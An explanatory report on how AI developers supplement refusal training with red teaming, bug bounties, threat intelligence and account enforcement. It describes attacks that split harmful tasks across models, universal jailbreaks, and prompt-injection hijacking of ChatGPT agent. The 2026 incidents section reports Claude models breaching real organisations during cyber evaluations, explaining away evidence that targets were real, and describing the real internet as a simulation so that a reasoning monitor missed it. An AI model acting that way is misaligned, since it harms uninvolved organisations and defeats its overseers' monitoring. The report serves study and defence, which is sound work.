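# How AI developers find weaknesses and investigate abuse beyond training models to refuse

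## Refusal training and the teams that work beside it

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests by itself. A large language model is a program that learns from a vast amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, turn these models into assistants for the public. Without further training, a model will help with a fraudulent email about as readily as with a birthday card. Refusal training is the first safeguard against such misuse, and probably the only one that most users notice.

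The same companies also pay people to attack their products, reward outsiders who report flaws, investigate organised abusers and review suspicious accounts. They need to do this even though their models are trained to refuse, mostly because a model has so little information when it responds.

### How a model learns to decline

*Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) describes the standard procedure in four steps. First, people write good answers to a set of prompts; for a harmful prompt, the good answer may be a refusal. Second, the developer trains the model to imitate these answers. Third, people rank several answers to the same prompt, and the developer uses the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. Finally, the assistant answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm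 adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If the human raters consistently rank a polite refusal above working instructions for a poison, this training makes the assistant more likely to refuse, including on prompts that no rater read.

For years, refusal training taught models either to comply with a request or to refuse it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), a paper from OpenAI, illustrates the problem with two prompts that ask for the same technical figures for setting off a pyrotechnic charge remotely. One reads like an engineering exercise, and o3, an OpenAI model with refusal training, answered it in full. The other is worded slightly more bluntly, and o3 refused it outright. The training had taught o3 to sort prompts by apparent intent, which depends on the wording, but the danger came from the answer and was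 the same in both cases.

OpenAI's remedy, which it used for GPT-5, goes by the name of safe-completion. The model learns three kinds of response: a full answer, a partial answer that stays at a high level, and a refusal that gives a reason and points to alternatives. During the reward stage each answer receives two scores between 0 and 1, one for safety (*s*) and one for helpfulness (*h*), and the reward is their product:

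*r* = *h* · *s*

A severe violation has *s* = 0 and gets no reward, however useful it is. A bare refusal is safe but has a low *h*, so it gets little reward too. On a risky question, the highest reward goes to a safe answer that still gives the user something, such as the relevant regulations or a suggestion to consult a licensed professional. If the user states an intention to hurt someone, the policy still calls for a refusal, even if the information itself would be harmless.

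Yuan and colleagues compared the two methods on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests (those that can serve legitimate or harmful purposes) and by 10 points on malicious ones. A second comparison is better evidence because its two models differed only in their safety training, whereas GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways. The gains were smaller in this comparison, with safety improving on dual-use prompts, staying about level on malicious ones, and declining slightly on malicious prompts about illicit activity. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model, and found the new model's answers more helpful far more often than they preferred the other's.

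The clearest benefit of safe-completion training may be that unsafe answers became less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. OpenAI's own automated graders produced these figures, so they deserve some caution. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of academic research that also moves beyond bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives. Yuan and colleagues present safe-completion as a replacement for refusal training. But if refusal training means any training that makes a model withhold harmful help on its own, safe-completion is a refinement of it and has most of the same limits.

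The advantages of refusal training are easy to undervalue. It acts on every request, because every request goes through the trained model. The developer pays most of its cost once and doesn't need to run a second program alongside each conversation. A classifier, by contrast, is a separate program, often a smaller model, that scores inputs, outputs or internal signals and can block or flag them. According to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), Anthropic's classifiers have to process trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) without much extra computing or interference with harmless use.

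A model can also decline a request without anyone reading the conversation, which protects users' privacy and reduces the strain on staff. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that safety and moderation work often involves sustained exposure to disturbing material. People who test a model for harmful behaviour before release still face that exposure, but refusal training keeps it from growing with every new user.

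### What the model cannot check

A model has only the text of a conversation and whatever else the developer feeds into it. If a user claims to be a nurse or a security researcher, the model can weigh how plausible the claim sounds but cannot verify it. Safe-completion reduces this problem, but it gives honest professionals less than their jobs require, because a liar could have sent the same message. A real solution has to come from outside the model. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that Anthropic now routes riskier dual-use security work through a verification programme, so that people who defend computer systems can keep using Claude for it.

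Abuse that develops over time is another difficulty. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) acknowledges that a single message may seem harmless while the pattern in a long conversation, or across several, suggests something worse. OpenAI adds that it has improved ChatGPT's recognition of warning signs in long conversations, so this limit is partly an engineering problem. Abuse across accounts is harder to recognize. When a person opens a second account, the model has no information about the first unless the developer has connected the two and passes that information on. Some of the evidence may also never reach the developer. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that abusers may use different AI models at different points in their work, so each company sees only part of the activity.

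### Harm divided among innocent requests

The most serious limit is that a user can split up a task. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, observed that many malicious tasks combine hard but harmless steps with easy but malicious ones. An abuser can take the hard steps to a capable, well-guarded model and the easy ones to a weaker model without guards. In one experiment, the goal was to produce working code with a deliberate security hole. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, each succeeded in at most about 3% of cases alone, but in 43% when used together. GPT-4 judged the results and another model wrote the tasks, so the exact figure matters less than the size of the increase.

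Nobody in this experiment used a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to answer requests its safeguards should block. The guarded model's safeguards held throughout. Jones and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly aligned model can enable harm without producing a malicious output, and it's difficult to see how better refusal training would prevent such harm.

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) set out to measure the effect on harder material. They needed questions that a weak model gets wrong, a model with strong safeguards refuses, and a strong model without safeguards can answer. Filtering 4,800 machine-generated candidates left 50 biology questions and some on cybersecurity. A small open model split each biology question into harmless-looking parts, sent them to a stronger model and assembled the replies.

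GPT-5 answered about 1% of the harmful questions when asked directly, but it answered 48% of the parts when the questions were divided up. Using these replies, the small model correctly answered about half of the original questions, compared with 19% for the best conventional jailbreak in the comparison. Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses, since the questions were multiple-choice, but the small model alone did no better than chance.

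The improvement seems to come from knowledge that the strong model would otherwise have refused to give, rather than from splitting a problem into steps, which often helps people. When Brown and colleagues tested splitting on questions that the strong model was willing to answer anyway, it made results worse. The improvement was also largest for the models that refuse most. On some of the more permissive models, an ordinary jailbreak worked as well or better.

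The exact percentages may not be reliable, because the set has only fifty questions, the "correct" answers are those on which several models agreed, and the tested systems date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may well do better. But the method doesn't depend on a defect that a developer could repair, because many of the parts are questions that a good assistant should answer. Brown and colleagues cite the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT, among other things, whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, and a model that refused such questions would be of little use. The problem now extends to agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tests them on 253 harmful tasks, each divided into about six harmless-looking steps.

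Brown and colleagues then tried to detect the attacks. They scored detectors on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation of harmful from harmless. An off-the-shelf classifier that read one prompt at a time scored 0.60 on the split-up questions, and 0.76 after training on examples of them. A larger model's score rose from 0.71 to 0.86 when it could read the most suspicious messages in a user's history together, so looking at the user instead of the single prompt helps a good deal. However, false positives (harmless requests or users that a safeguard flags or blocks) rise steeply when an abuser's harmful questions are rare among ordinary ones. The approach also assumes that all the messages can be traced to one identifiable person, which is an account problem that model training can't resolve.

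### Four roles around the model

Developers cover these gaps with people in four roles. At the developer's request, a red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Outsiders report flaws through a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay for reports of flaws that fall within stated rules. Threat intelligence staff investigate organised abusers, link their accounts and share what they find. Trust and safety staff write the usage rules, review flagged accounts and decide on warnings, bans and referrals.

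| Role | Who does the work | What they examine | When they act | What they hand over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red team | Staff, hired specialists, government testers | The model and its safeguards under attack | Mostly before a launch | Attacks that work, with the prompts behind them |
| Bug bounty | Independent researchers | Products already in use | Whenever someone finds a flaw | A report that others can reproduce |
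| Threat intelligence | Investigators and analysts | Groups of accounts and their traces elsewhere | After signs of organised abuse | Accounts to ban, descriptions of methods, warnings to others |
| Trust and safety | Policy writers, reviewers, enforcement staff | Flagged accounts and conversations | Continuously, after a flag or a complaint | Warnings, bans, referrals, revised rules |

Red teams can find weaknesses before anyone abuses them. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart, CAISI, and the independent evaluation group METR among the company's outside testers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* explains that the government bodies bring knowledge a software company seldom has in house, such as intelligence analysis. Anthropic also asks specialists in terrorism, child safety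 and mental health to test its usage policy, which may reveal weaknesses in the written rules rather than in the model.

Spelda and Stritecky argue that there are far too many possible conversations to test, so good results on a sample are a prediction about the rest. They think red teaming finds gaps but can't show that none remain. That seems right, and it is one reason to keep other people working after launch.

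Bug bounties bring in people the developer would never have thought to hire. In March, OpenAI opened a public bounty programme for safety flaws (OpenAI, 2026). It accepts, for instance, ways to evade an account ban and prompt injections, in which text planted in a web page, e-mail or file makes an AI system act on it as an instruction. An injection must work at least half the time to qualify. The programme excludes ordinary jailbreaks, and OpenAI runs separate private campaigns for certain kinds of harm, including biological harm. A bounty's rules therefore determine much of what the company hears about.

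Threat intelligence resembles detective work, and teams hire people with relevant experience. Jacob Klein, who leads the team at Anthropic, previously built the trust and safety organisation at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, according to RSA Conference's *Jacob Klein*. His team also looks for new ways around Anthropic's own safeguards, so its work overlaps with red teaming. Threat intelligence teams investigate a modest number of networks rather than large numbers of single prompts. OpenAI disrupted and reported just over 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025).

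OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) shows how investigators can find abuse that a model's refusals don't stop. OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts, probably run from China, whose operators posed online as Americans. ChatGPT had refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident for them, but it had written comments on electricity prices, formatted lists for spreadsheets and polished their work reports. Hardly any of these completed tasks look like ones a model should refuse when seen alone. However, the reports described how to build credible false personas and avoid detection, and the comments appeared on X accounts that were likely fake. Investigators could connect these facts, which the model could not do while answering one request at a time.

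OpenAI found almost no real engagement with the posts. It is also an interested party, since the same report describes a second campaign aimed at the company itself, and outsiders can't fully check OpenAI's attribution. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a similar, earlier case. ChatGPT declined to help plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the same user had also asked it to edit status reports on covert operations.

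Trust and safety handles the larger volume. At OpenAI, automated systems flag an account or conversation, and a trained reviewer reads it in context. The reviewer may dismiss the flag, pass the case on for closer examination or find an offence that warrants a ban. Users can appeal. If a conversation points to an imminent and credible danger to others, OpenAI notifies the police. It reports apparent child sexual abuse material to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such reports, as its *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* sets out. Because these decisions affect people outside the chat, and both wrongly acting and failing to act can do harm, it would be unwise to leave them to a reward model.

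### From a finding to a protection

A finding protects people only once someone acts on it. It goes through five stages: report, triage, decision, change and retest. The report may come from any of the four roles. In triage, staff establish whether the problem is real, how serious it is and who should handle it, which is why OpenAI's safety and security bounty teams pass reports to each other. Someone with authority then decides what to change.

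Retraining can correct many related answers at once, because the model generalises from new examples, but it takes time and may disrupt behaviour that was fine before. A classifier can target one kind of harm without altering the model, and Spelda and Stritecky cite some evidence that classifiers make jailbreaks harder. A product limit removes or restricts a feature. A ban blocks one person's access but leaves the weakness open to everyone else. A referral passes the case to an authority with powers that a company lacks.

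Anthropic reports that before it launched a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, its evaluators concluded that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam. The company responded by adding new detection methods and an option to turn the tool off for accounts that showed signs of misuse. Claude could still refuse obvious spam requests, but turning off the tool also works against someone whose individual requests look ordinary. Sometimes the right change has nothing to do with refusal. When an outside institute helped Anthropic find that Claude might give outdated information about the 2024 American election, the company added a banner that directed users to an authoritative source.

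The last step is a retest, in which the tester repeats the original attack, tries variations, and checks that harmless requests still go through. This is routine in red teaming, at least in principle. Spelda and Stritecky describe a cycle in which developers retrain on the prompts that testers found and then test again. Retesting is less visible elsewhere. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists six steps (detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen, share), but not a retest. The team may well do one, but outsiders can't tell from the list whether a strengthened safeguard would have stopped the original abuser.

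### Repeated tries

A small calculation shows why action against accounts matters even when a model refuses almost everything. The numbers are illustrative, and they assume that tries are independent, so that one failure neither helps nor hinders the next. Suppose that each try at getting a harmful answer succeeds with probability 1%. The chance that 500 tries all fail is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. The chance of at least one success is therefore

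1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99%.

If the developer bans the account after five tries, the chance of success falls to 1 − 0.99^5, about 5%. Matching this with better refusal training alone would be hard. Even if training cut the success rate of each try tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, a user with 500 tries would still have about a 39% chance of succeeding.

Real abusers learn from their failures, which makes the true odds worse for the developer than these, though they sometimes repeat a hopeless approach, which improves the odds. Assuming a ban after five tries also favours the developer. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes a warning or a blocked prompt as the typical response, and reserves bans for egregious behaviour in very limited circumstances. A stricter rule would catch more abusers, but also more novelists and curious students. What the developer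 counts also matters, because a person who divides a task into innocent parts produces fewer refusals and flags than one who keeps asking for the whole.

The 5% figure holds only while the developer can recognise a banned user who returns on a new account. Under the same assumptions, fourteen new accounts of five tries each give the user 70 tries and slightly better than even odds of success, and a hundred accounts bring the odds back to 99%. OpenAI says that a ban may extend to a user's other accounts and include steps to detect new ones, though a banned user can still go undetected on a second account.

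## Red teaming before a launch: ChatGPT agent, 2025

A developer can ask people to attack its product and learn, before any abuser does, how many tries an attack takes. OpenAI did this on a large scale for ChatGPT agent, which it released on 17 July 2025. The product combines a multi-step research assistant with one that operates a web browser. It can also run code and read from services that the user connects, such as Google Drive. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document published with the launch, describes human red teaming for biological risk and prompt injection.

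Biology mattered so much because OpenAI had decided to treat ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks. A model counts as High if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this. But each of its recent models had moved a little closer to the threshold, and the company applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. NTI's *Risky Business*, an outside assessment, presents this decision as an example for other developers to follow.

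Testers therefore faced several layers of safeguards. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse any help with biological weapons and to give only general answers about risky dual-use biology. One classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a second, slower one checked whether the content was dangerous enough to block. Automated systems and specialists also looked for accounts to ban.

### Attacks on the biology safeguards

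One group of testers was 16 people with doctorates relevant to biosafety who had all taken part in OpenAI's earlier tests. They used an early version of the product with its safeguards switched on and tried to get as much as they could from a list of dangerous content. They sent in 179 submissions, of which they judged 110 unsafe and flagged the other 69 for a second look, including 25 in which the agent had been needlessly cautious.

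Only 16 submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal threshold for biological risk. OpenAI says it dealt with each one before the launch, either by changing the product or its moderation or by deciding that the content was permissible. It doesn't say how many it resolved in each way, so readers can't tell how many of the submissions revealed real weaknesses. It also doesn't describe anyone repeating these attacks after the changes. However, it did test a new version of the second classifier on a set that included borderline questions and jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. The new version caught 84% of the dangerous content in that set.

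OpenAI also tested the model without the classifiers on the hardest prompts from its biology specialists. The model answered safely 87.9% of the time, so another safeguard would have to stop unsafe answers to about one prompt in eight.

FAR.AI, an independent research group, spent 40 hours testing the product over two weeks. It found three weaknesses that let an attacker get past some layers of safeguards but not all, and judged the product more resistant than comparable models to jailbreaks on biological topics. It also warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use. If an attacker defeated that monitoring, many of the other safeguards might also fail.

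The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had by far the deepest access. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institute began testing in May and received unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse and the monitoring models' written reasoning. OpenAI also turned off account bans for the testers. Ordinary abusers have none of this access, so some findings are less alarming than they sound. For the same reason, a failure to find anything is much better evidence of safety than it would be if the testers had only ordinary access.

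UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, which are reusable jailbreaks that work on most harmful requests in a domain. Over four rounds it found seven that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. By September, it had contributed to more than a dozen detailed reports on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. Some of the reports concerned configuration errors that let harmful content in or out without triggering any moderation. OpenAI responded with product fixes, corrections to its enforcement system and extra training for its classifiers.

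This is the best example of retesting in the exercise. The institute attacked, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the institute attacked again, with meetings about once a week. But OpenAI launched the agent before the cycle was finished. The system card reports that OpenAI had patched all seven attacks but had not yet shared the updated system for further testing.

OpenAI reports that UK AISI thought the safeguards became substantially stronger. Toward the end of testing, developing a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. A real abuser would probably be banned before finishing one, though this is an inference because the testers worked with bans disabled. OpenAI tested the bans separately by running two days of red-team traffic through its enforcement process. The process queued every active tester for high-risk review, and staff banned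 the accounts.

That result is encouraging, but the test was a bit easy. People who ask a chatbot for dangerous biological information all day are much easier to notice than someone who asks a few questions a week from several accounts. OpenAI's threat model assumes that an attacker would need weeks or months.

The company also considered whether users could collect harmless pieces of information that add up to something dangerous, the weakness that Jones, Brown and their colleagues had measured. It rated this risk as low, citing a quiz in which people with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology had an hour to answer questions about producing a dangerous agent. They used either ordinary resources such as search engines, or those resources plus ChatGPT agent. For one dangerous agent, the average score was 44.7% without ChatGPT agent and 50.5% with it. For the other, the scores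 were 37.8% and 36.9%. The study had enough participants to detect a large benefit, but it could have missed a modest one. An hour-long quiz is also a poor test of what a patient person could do by dividing up a task, so it seems like weak evidence for the low rating.

### When an outsider takes over the agent

The user is the attacker in all the attacks described so far, but in a prompt injection, a stranger attacks the user through an agent that can access the user's files and accounts.

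CAISI, the American institute, found the most serious known weakness in ChatGPT agent. It used early access to learn how the system worked and then attacked the released product, so testing before launch had apparently missed the flaws. CAISI found two security vulnerabilities that at first looked useless because other protections blocked them. It then combined them with a hijacking of the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, the attack could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

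OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the report, but doesn't mention a retest in its account. A company can often patch a conventional software flaw that quickly, but the hijacking had also got past several AI-based protections, and that weakness is less likely to be fixable in a day.

| Testers | Access | Time | Findings | Response | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 biosafety specialists | Early product with safeguards on | No figure given | 16 submissions above the risk threshold | Changes, or a ruling that the content was permissible, before launch | None described for these submissions |
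| FAR.AI | ChatGPT agent | 40 hours over two weeks | Three partial weaknesses | None described | None described |
| UK AISI | Prototypes, internal policy, monitors' reasoning, bans off | From May, through the August launch of GPT-5 | Seven universal jailbreaks that worked on early versions | All seven patched by launch | Repeated rounds of attack and repair |
| CAISI | Early access, then the released product | July | Two flaws that allowed a takeover | Fix within one business day | None described |

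Refusal training helps much less against a takeover than against a jailbreak, because an injected instruction may involve only harmless-looking actions, such as opening a link or copying a document. Agents are meant to do these things, and the same instruction would be fine coming from the user. The action is wrong because the instruction came from a stranger. A model that refused all such actions would be safe, but it would be useless as an agent.

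Developers can separately train a model to ignore instructions in the material it reads. OpenAI did this for ChatGPT agent, with mixed results. In tests of the model alone, it ignored 99.5% of artificial injections in a text browser and 95% of those from red-team scenarios in a visual browser. It did worse when the injection tried to extract private data, resisting 78% of attacks on data already in the conversation and 67% of those that required it to fetch the data. An earlier OpenAI browsing agent built on o3 had scored higher on both, at 80% and 75%.

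This training could not repair the conventional flaws that CAISI found, because they weren't in the model. Much of the protection therefore has to limit what a hijacked agent can do. ChatGPT agent asks for confirmation before actions such as sending an email or completing a purchase. On sensitive sites, such as a bank's, it stops if the user stops watching. At launch, OpenAI also restricted the network access of the agent's code-running tool and turned off ChatGPT's memory, so that an injection could not extract what was stored there.

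The reports of these successes come mainly from OpenAI itself. NIST (2025), the standards agency that houses CAISI, and UK AISI both confirmed that they had worked with the company but referred readers to the companies' posts for details.

### Microsoft's hundred products

Six months before the launch, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) argued that testers should attack whole systems. The paper came from Microsoft's AI red team, which had carried out more than 80 operations by October 2024. In the team's experience, an attack that works on a bare model may fail against the finished product, and testers who look only at the model will miss flaws in the software around it.

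One case involved an application that used AI to process videos. An outdated video component could have given an attacker access to internal resources, a weakness that refusal training would not have addressed. The service's developers updated the component and isolated it from the network.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that simple, handmade attacks often worked as well as mathematically optimised ones, and sometimes better. A developer may therefore find it more useful to hire someone who understands how the parts of a product fit together than someone with a clever algorithm.

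They don't think people can do all the work by hand, however. Their team built PyRIT, a free tool that varies prompts, runs attacks automatically and scores the answers. A model can respond differently to the same prompt, so repeating an attack many times also helps the team estimate how often it succeeds. Automated scoring works well for simple questions, such as whether an answer contains hate speech. It is less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity or weapons, where the team had to consult specialists. People also have to decide which harms to look for and judge whether a chatbot's reply to someone in distress was a good one.

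The tests of ChatGPT agent similarly combined human and automated work. UK AISI found jailbreaks both by hand and with automated attacks, and CAISI used ChatGPT agent itself to help look for flaws. But the decisive step was CAISI's realisation that two apparently harmless vulnerabilities became dangerous when combined with a hijacked agent. OpenAI credits this to a team that knew both conventional security and AI.

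Bullwinkel and colleagues describe cases from their own team's work and do not report success rates, so their lessons are closer to professional advice than to measurement. They expect rounds of attack and repair to make a system harder to break, but they call it unrealistic to think that technical advances alone could guarantee safety.

### Is it a test or a reassurance?

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) were more sceptical of red teaming as practised in its early years. They examined 104 research papers and six public cases, including tests of GPT-4 and two versions of Claude. People used the term for both tasks that took a crowdworker under an hour and expert work that lasted six months or more. Testers with little time tended to return to whichever harm was easiest to produce and left more complicated harms untested.

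Red teaming found problematic behaviour in all six cases, and none led the developer to withhold the model. Only half of the cases included public examples of the findings, and outsiders often couldn't tell whether the developer had fixed the problems. Feffer and colleagues concluded that offering red teaming as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", a show of protection. They still wanted companies to use it, because in every case it had exposed behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to miss. They also wanted developers to answer a list of questions about each exercise, such as who the testers were, what access they had and how anyone would check the fixes.

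By that standard, the biology testing of ChatGPT agent was a real improvement. OpenAI described the threat, the testers' qualifications, their access and the number of findings. The prompt-injection testing was much closer to what Feffer and colleagues criticised. The system card says that several cybersecurity organisations did the testing, but doesn't name them or list what they found, because details might help attackers. That is a fair reason, but it means readers mostly have to take the company's word for the testing.

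OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* has since set out what outside evaluations should disclose, including the exact system tested, the testers' tools and resources, and the checks on the results. This addresses the missing definition fairly well, but it does less to give testers power over a release. Feffer and colleagues pointed out that a company's own testers may never recommend blocking a release, while outsiders who would recommend it can't enforce it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent after an internal advisory group judged the safeguards sufficient, and the company's work with the government institutes was voluntary.

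Control over publication is part of the same problem. When METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in 2026, Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they changed none of their conclusions and that Anthropic redacted nothing. Even so, readers have to wonder whether other reviews done on such terms were blocked.

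Anthropic relaxed its restrictions that October and gave six METR employees access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They may publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions for matters such as customer data. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that six people cannot audit a company of that kind and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He still prefers the arrangement to having none, which seems about right.

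### Tests that did harm

Feffer and colleagues worried that tests might achieve too little. In 2026, tests also led to break-ins at uninvolved organisations. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched records of its own cybersecurity evaluations, in which a model has to break into a fictional target.

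Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reports that Claude models breached three real organisations. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs. It stopped all cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began looking, and tried to notify the organisations four days later. The two it reached had not noticed the breaches. In the worst incident, the model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data.

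The test machines should have been cut off from the internet, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment, had left them connected. The models were told in their instructions that they had no connection. They had their usual safety training, but to measure what they could do, Anthropic had removed the classifiers and monitoring that protect its public products. Refusal training was a weak barrier here because the models' task was to carry out an attack, and a model that declined would have been useless for the test.

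At first, Anthropic attributed the breaches mostly to the faulty set-up. It revised this view in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which also disclosed a fourth incident that the first search had missed. The company now thought the models had explained away good evidence that their targets were real and had been reckless in pursuing the task. One model had recognised a real company and carried on. Anthropic acknowledged that its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

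On 4 August, UK AISI, a government body, also reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests, for which it had deliberately given the model internet access. METR (2026) made an initial search of its own evaluations and found no evidence that agents had hacked anyone outside them.

Anthropic kept external cyber evaluations of unreleased models on hold while it changed the rules. It also briefly paused its internal ones and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Under the new rules, evaluators should provide no internet access by default and verify this before every evaluation. They should also confirm that the exercise has a solution, since a model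 with an impossible task is more likely to look elsewhere. The instructions must name the permitted targets and explicitly forbid all others, not just state that the internet is unavailable.

A monitor must also watch each run as it happens, end it if the model leaves the permitted area, and alert a person. Anthropic tested its new monitors on the incidents, and those that block actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed one of the worst cases because the model had described the real internet as a simulation. External evaluations had resumed by 31 August. Some still need internet access, and before running those, Anthropic and the outside testers must work out whether they can reliably stop a model that leaves the permitted area.

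## Refusal training alone against added classifiers: the measured difference

OpenAI's test of ChatGPT agent without its classifiers showed how the model did by itself, but not how much the classifiers added. Measuring that requires running the same attacks on the same model with and without them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) ran this comparison for questions about chemical weapons in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Their results are probably the most direct evidence of how well refusal training works by itself, although Anthropic was testing its own product.

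### How written rules become classifiers

The "constitution" in the title is a list of rules, in ordinary language, for what the classifiers should block and allow. The chemical version forbids purifying restricted chemicals and allows explaining high-school chemistry. Without the list of permitted topics, a classifier tends to flag too much harmless chemistry.

Anthropic gives the rules to a model that has had no refusal training, so it will write harmful examples on request. This model produces questions in every category, with harmful and harmless answers to each. Another model removes accidental refusals. Automated tools then translate and paraphrase the examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and an automated red team adds new attacks. Anthropic then adds harmless questions written by contractors and trains the classifiers on all of it. If a new danger appears, staff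 can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real abuse.

The input classifier reads the user's prompt, and the output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it. After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The system cuts the answer off at the first token where this probability exceeds a set threshold. A single high estimate is enough to end an answer, so training gradually shifts from evaluating each token's estimate separately to evaluating the highest estimate so far.

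### What refusal training stopped by itself

For the main comparison, Sharma and colleagues combined known and new jailbreak techniques into thousands of attacks on ten chemical-weapons questions. They kept only the attacks that got harmful answers from a model without safety training, then tried those on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time with refusal training alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers added, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's shorter account of the work. The test included techniques that the classifiers had not been trained on.

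The 86% is the share of attacks that got past Claude's refusal training, which stopped about one in seven. The test excluded plain requests and any attack too weak to work on an unprotected model, so the figure isn't the share of all harmful requests that Claude answered.

A second comparison used a random tenth of the human-written prompts from an earlier bounty test. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and refusal training lowered this to about 14%. An input classifier reduced it to 2%, and both classifiers together reduced it to 0.5%. Even the model without safety training had a low rate, probably because the testers disguised their questions so heavily that the harmful part was often lost.

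| Safeguards | Success of machine-generated attacks | Success of a sample of human attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | Not comparable, because the test kept only attacks that worked here | about 16% |
| Refusal training alone | 86% | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | Not given | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 4.4% | 0.5% |

The columns describe slightly different systems, since the classifiers behind the human sample were an earlier and stricter version. But refusal training contributed little in either case. This is partly because the testers were trying to get past a model that already had refusal training, so they probably dropped any approach it refused outright. The comparisons measure what refusal training adds against determined attackers, and it is likely to do much better against everyone else.

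In a sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, the classifiers raised the share of refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic notes that the increase wasn't statistically significant, which means the sample was too small to establish an increase, not that there was none. The increase was more noticeable on questions about chemistry, where a false positive is most likely to get in the way of a student or a professional. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

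### The bounty test and the public challenge

Anthropic had run the bounty test earlier, on a prototype. It invited 405 of 800 applicants to attack the prototype, and about 183 actively took part over two months. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the attacks, with a best estimate of 4,720.

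None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even though an answer counted if it had half the detail an unprotected model would have given. Nine reports contained answers to more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required the full detail, no report had answers to more than five. Many of the better results also involved exploiting the automated grading. Some testers, for instance, got the model to write at such length that its answer happened to include enough of the technical terms on the grader's list.

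Anthropic traced an apparent universal jailbreak in one report to a programming error in the software around the classifier. The classifier had flagged the answer, but the error allowed testers to receive up to 128 more tokens after a flag.

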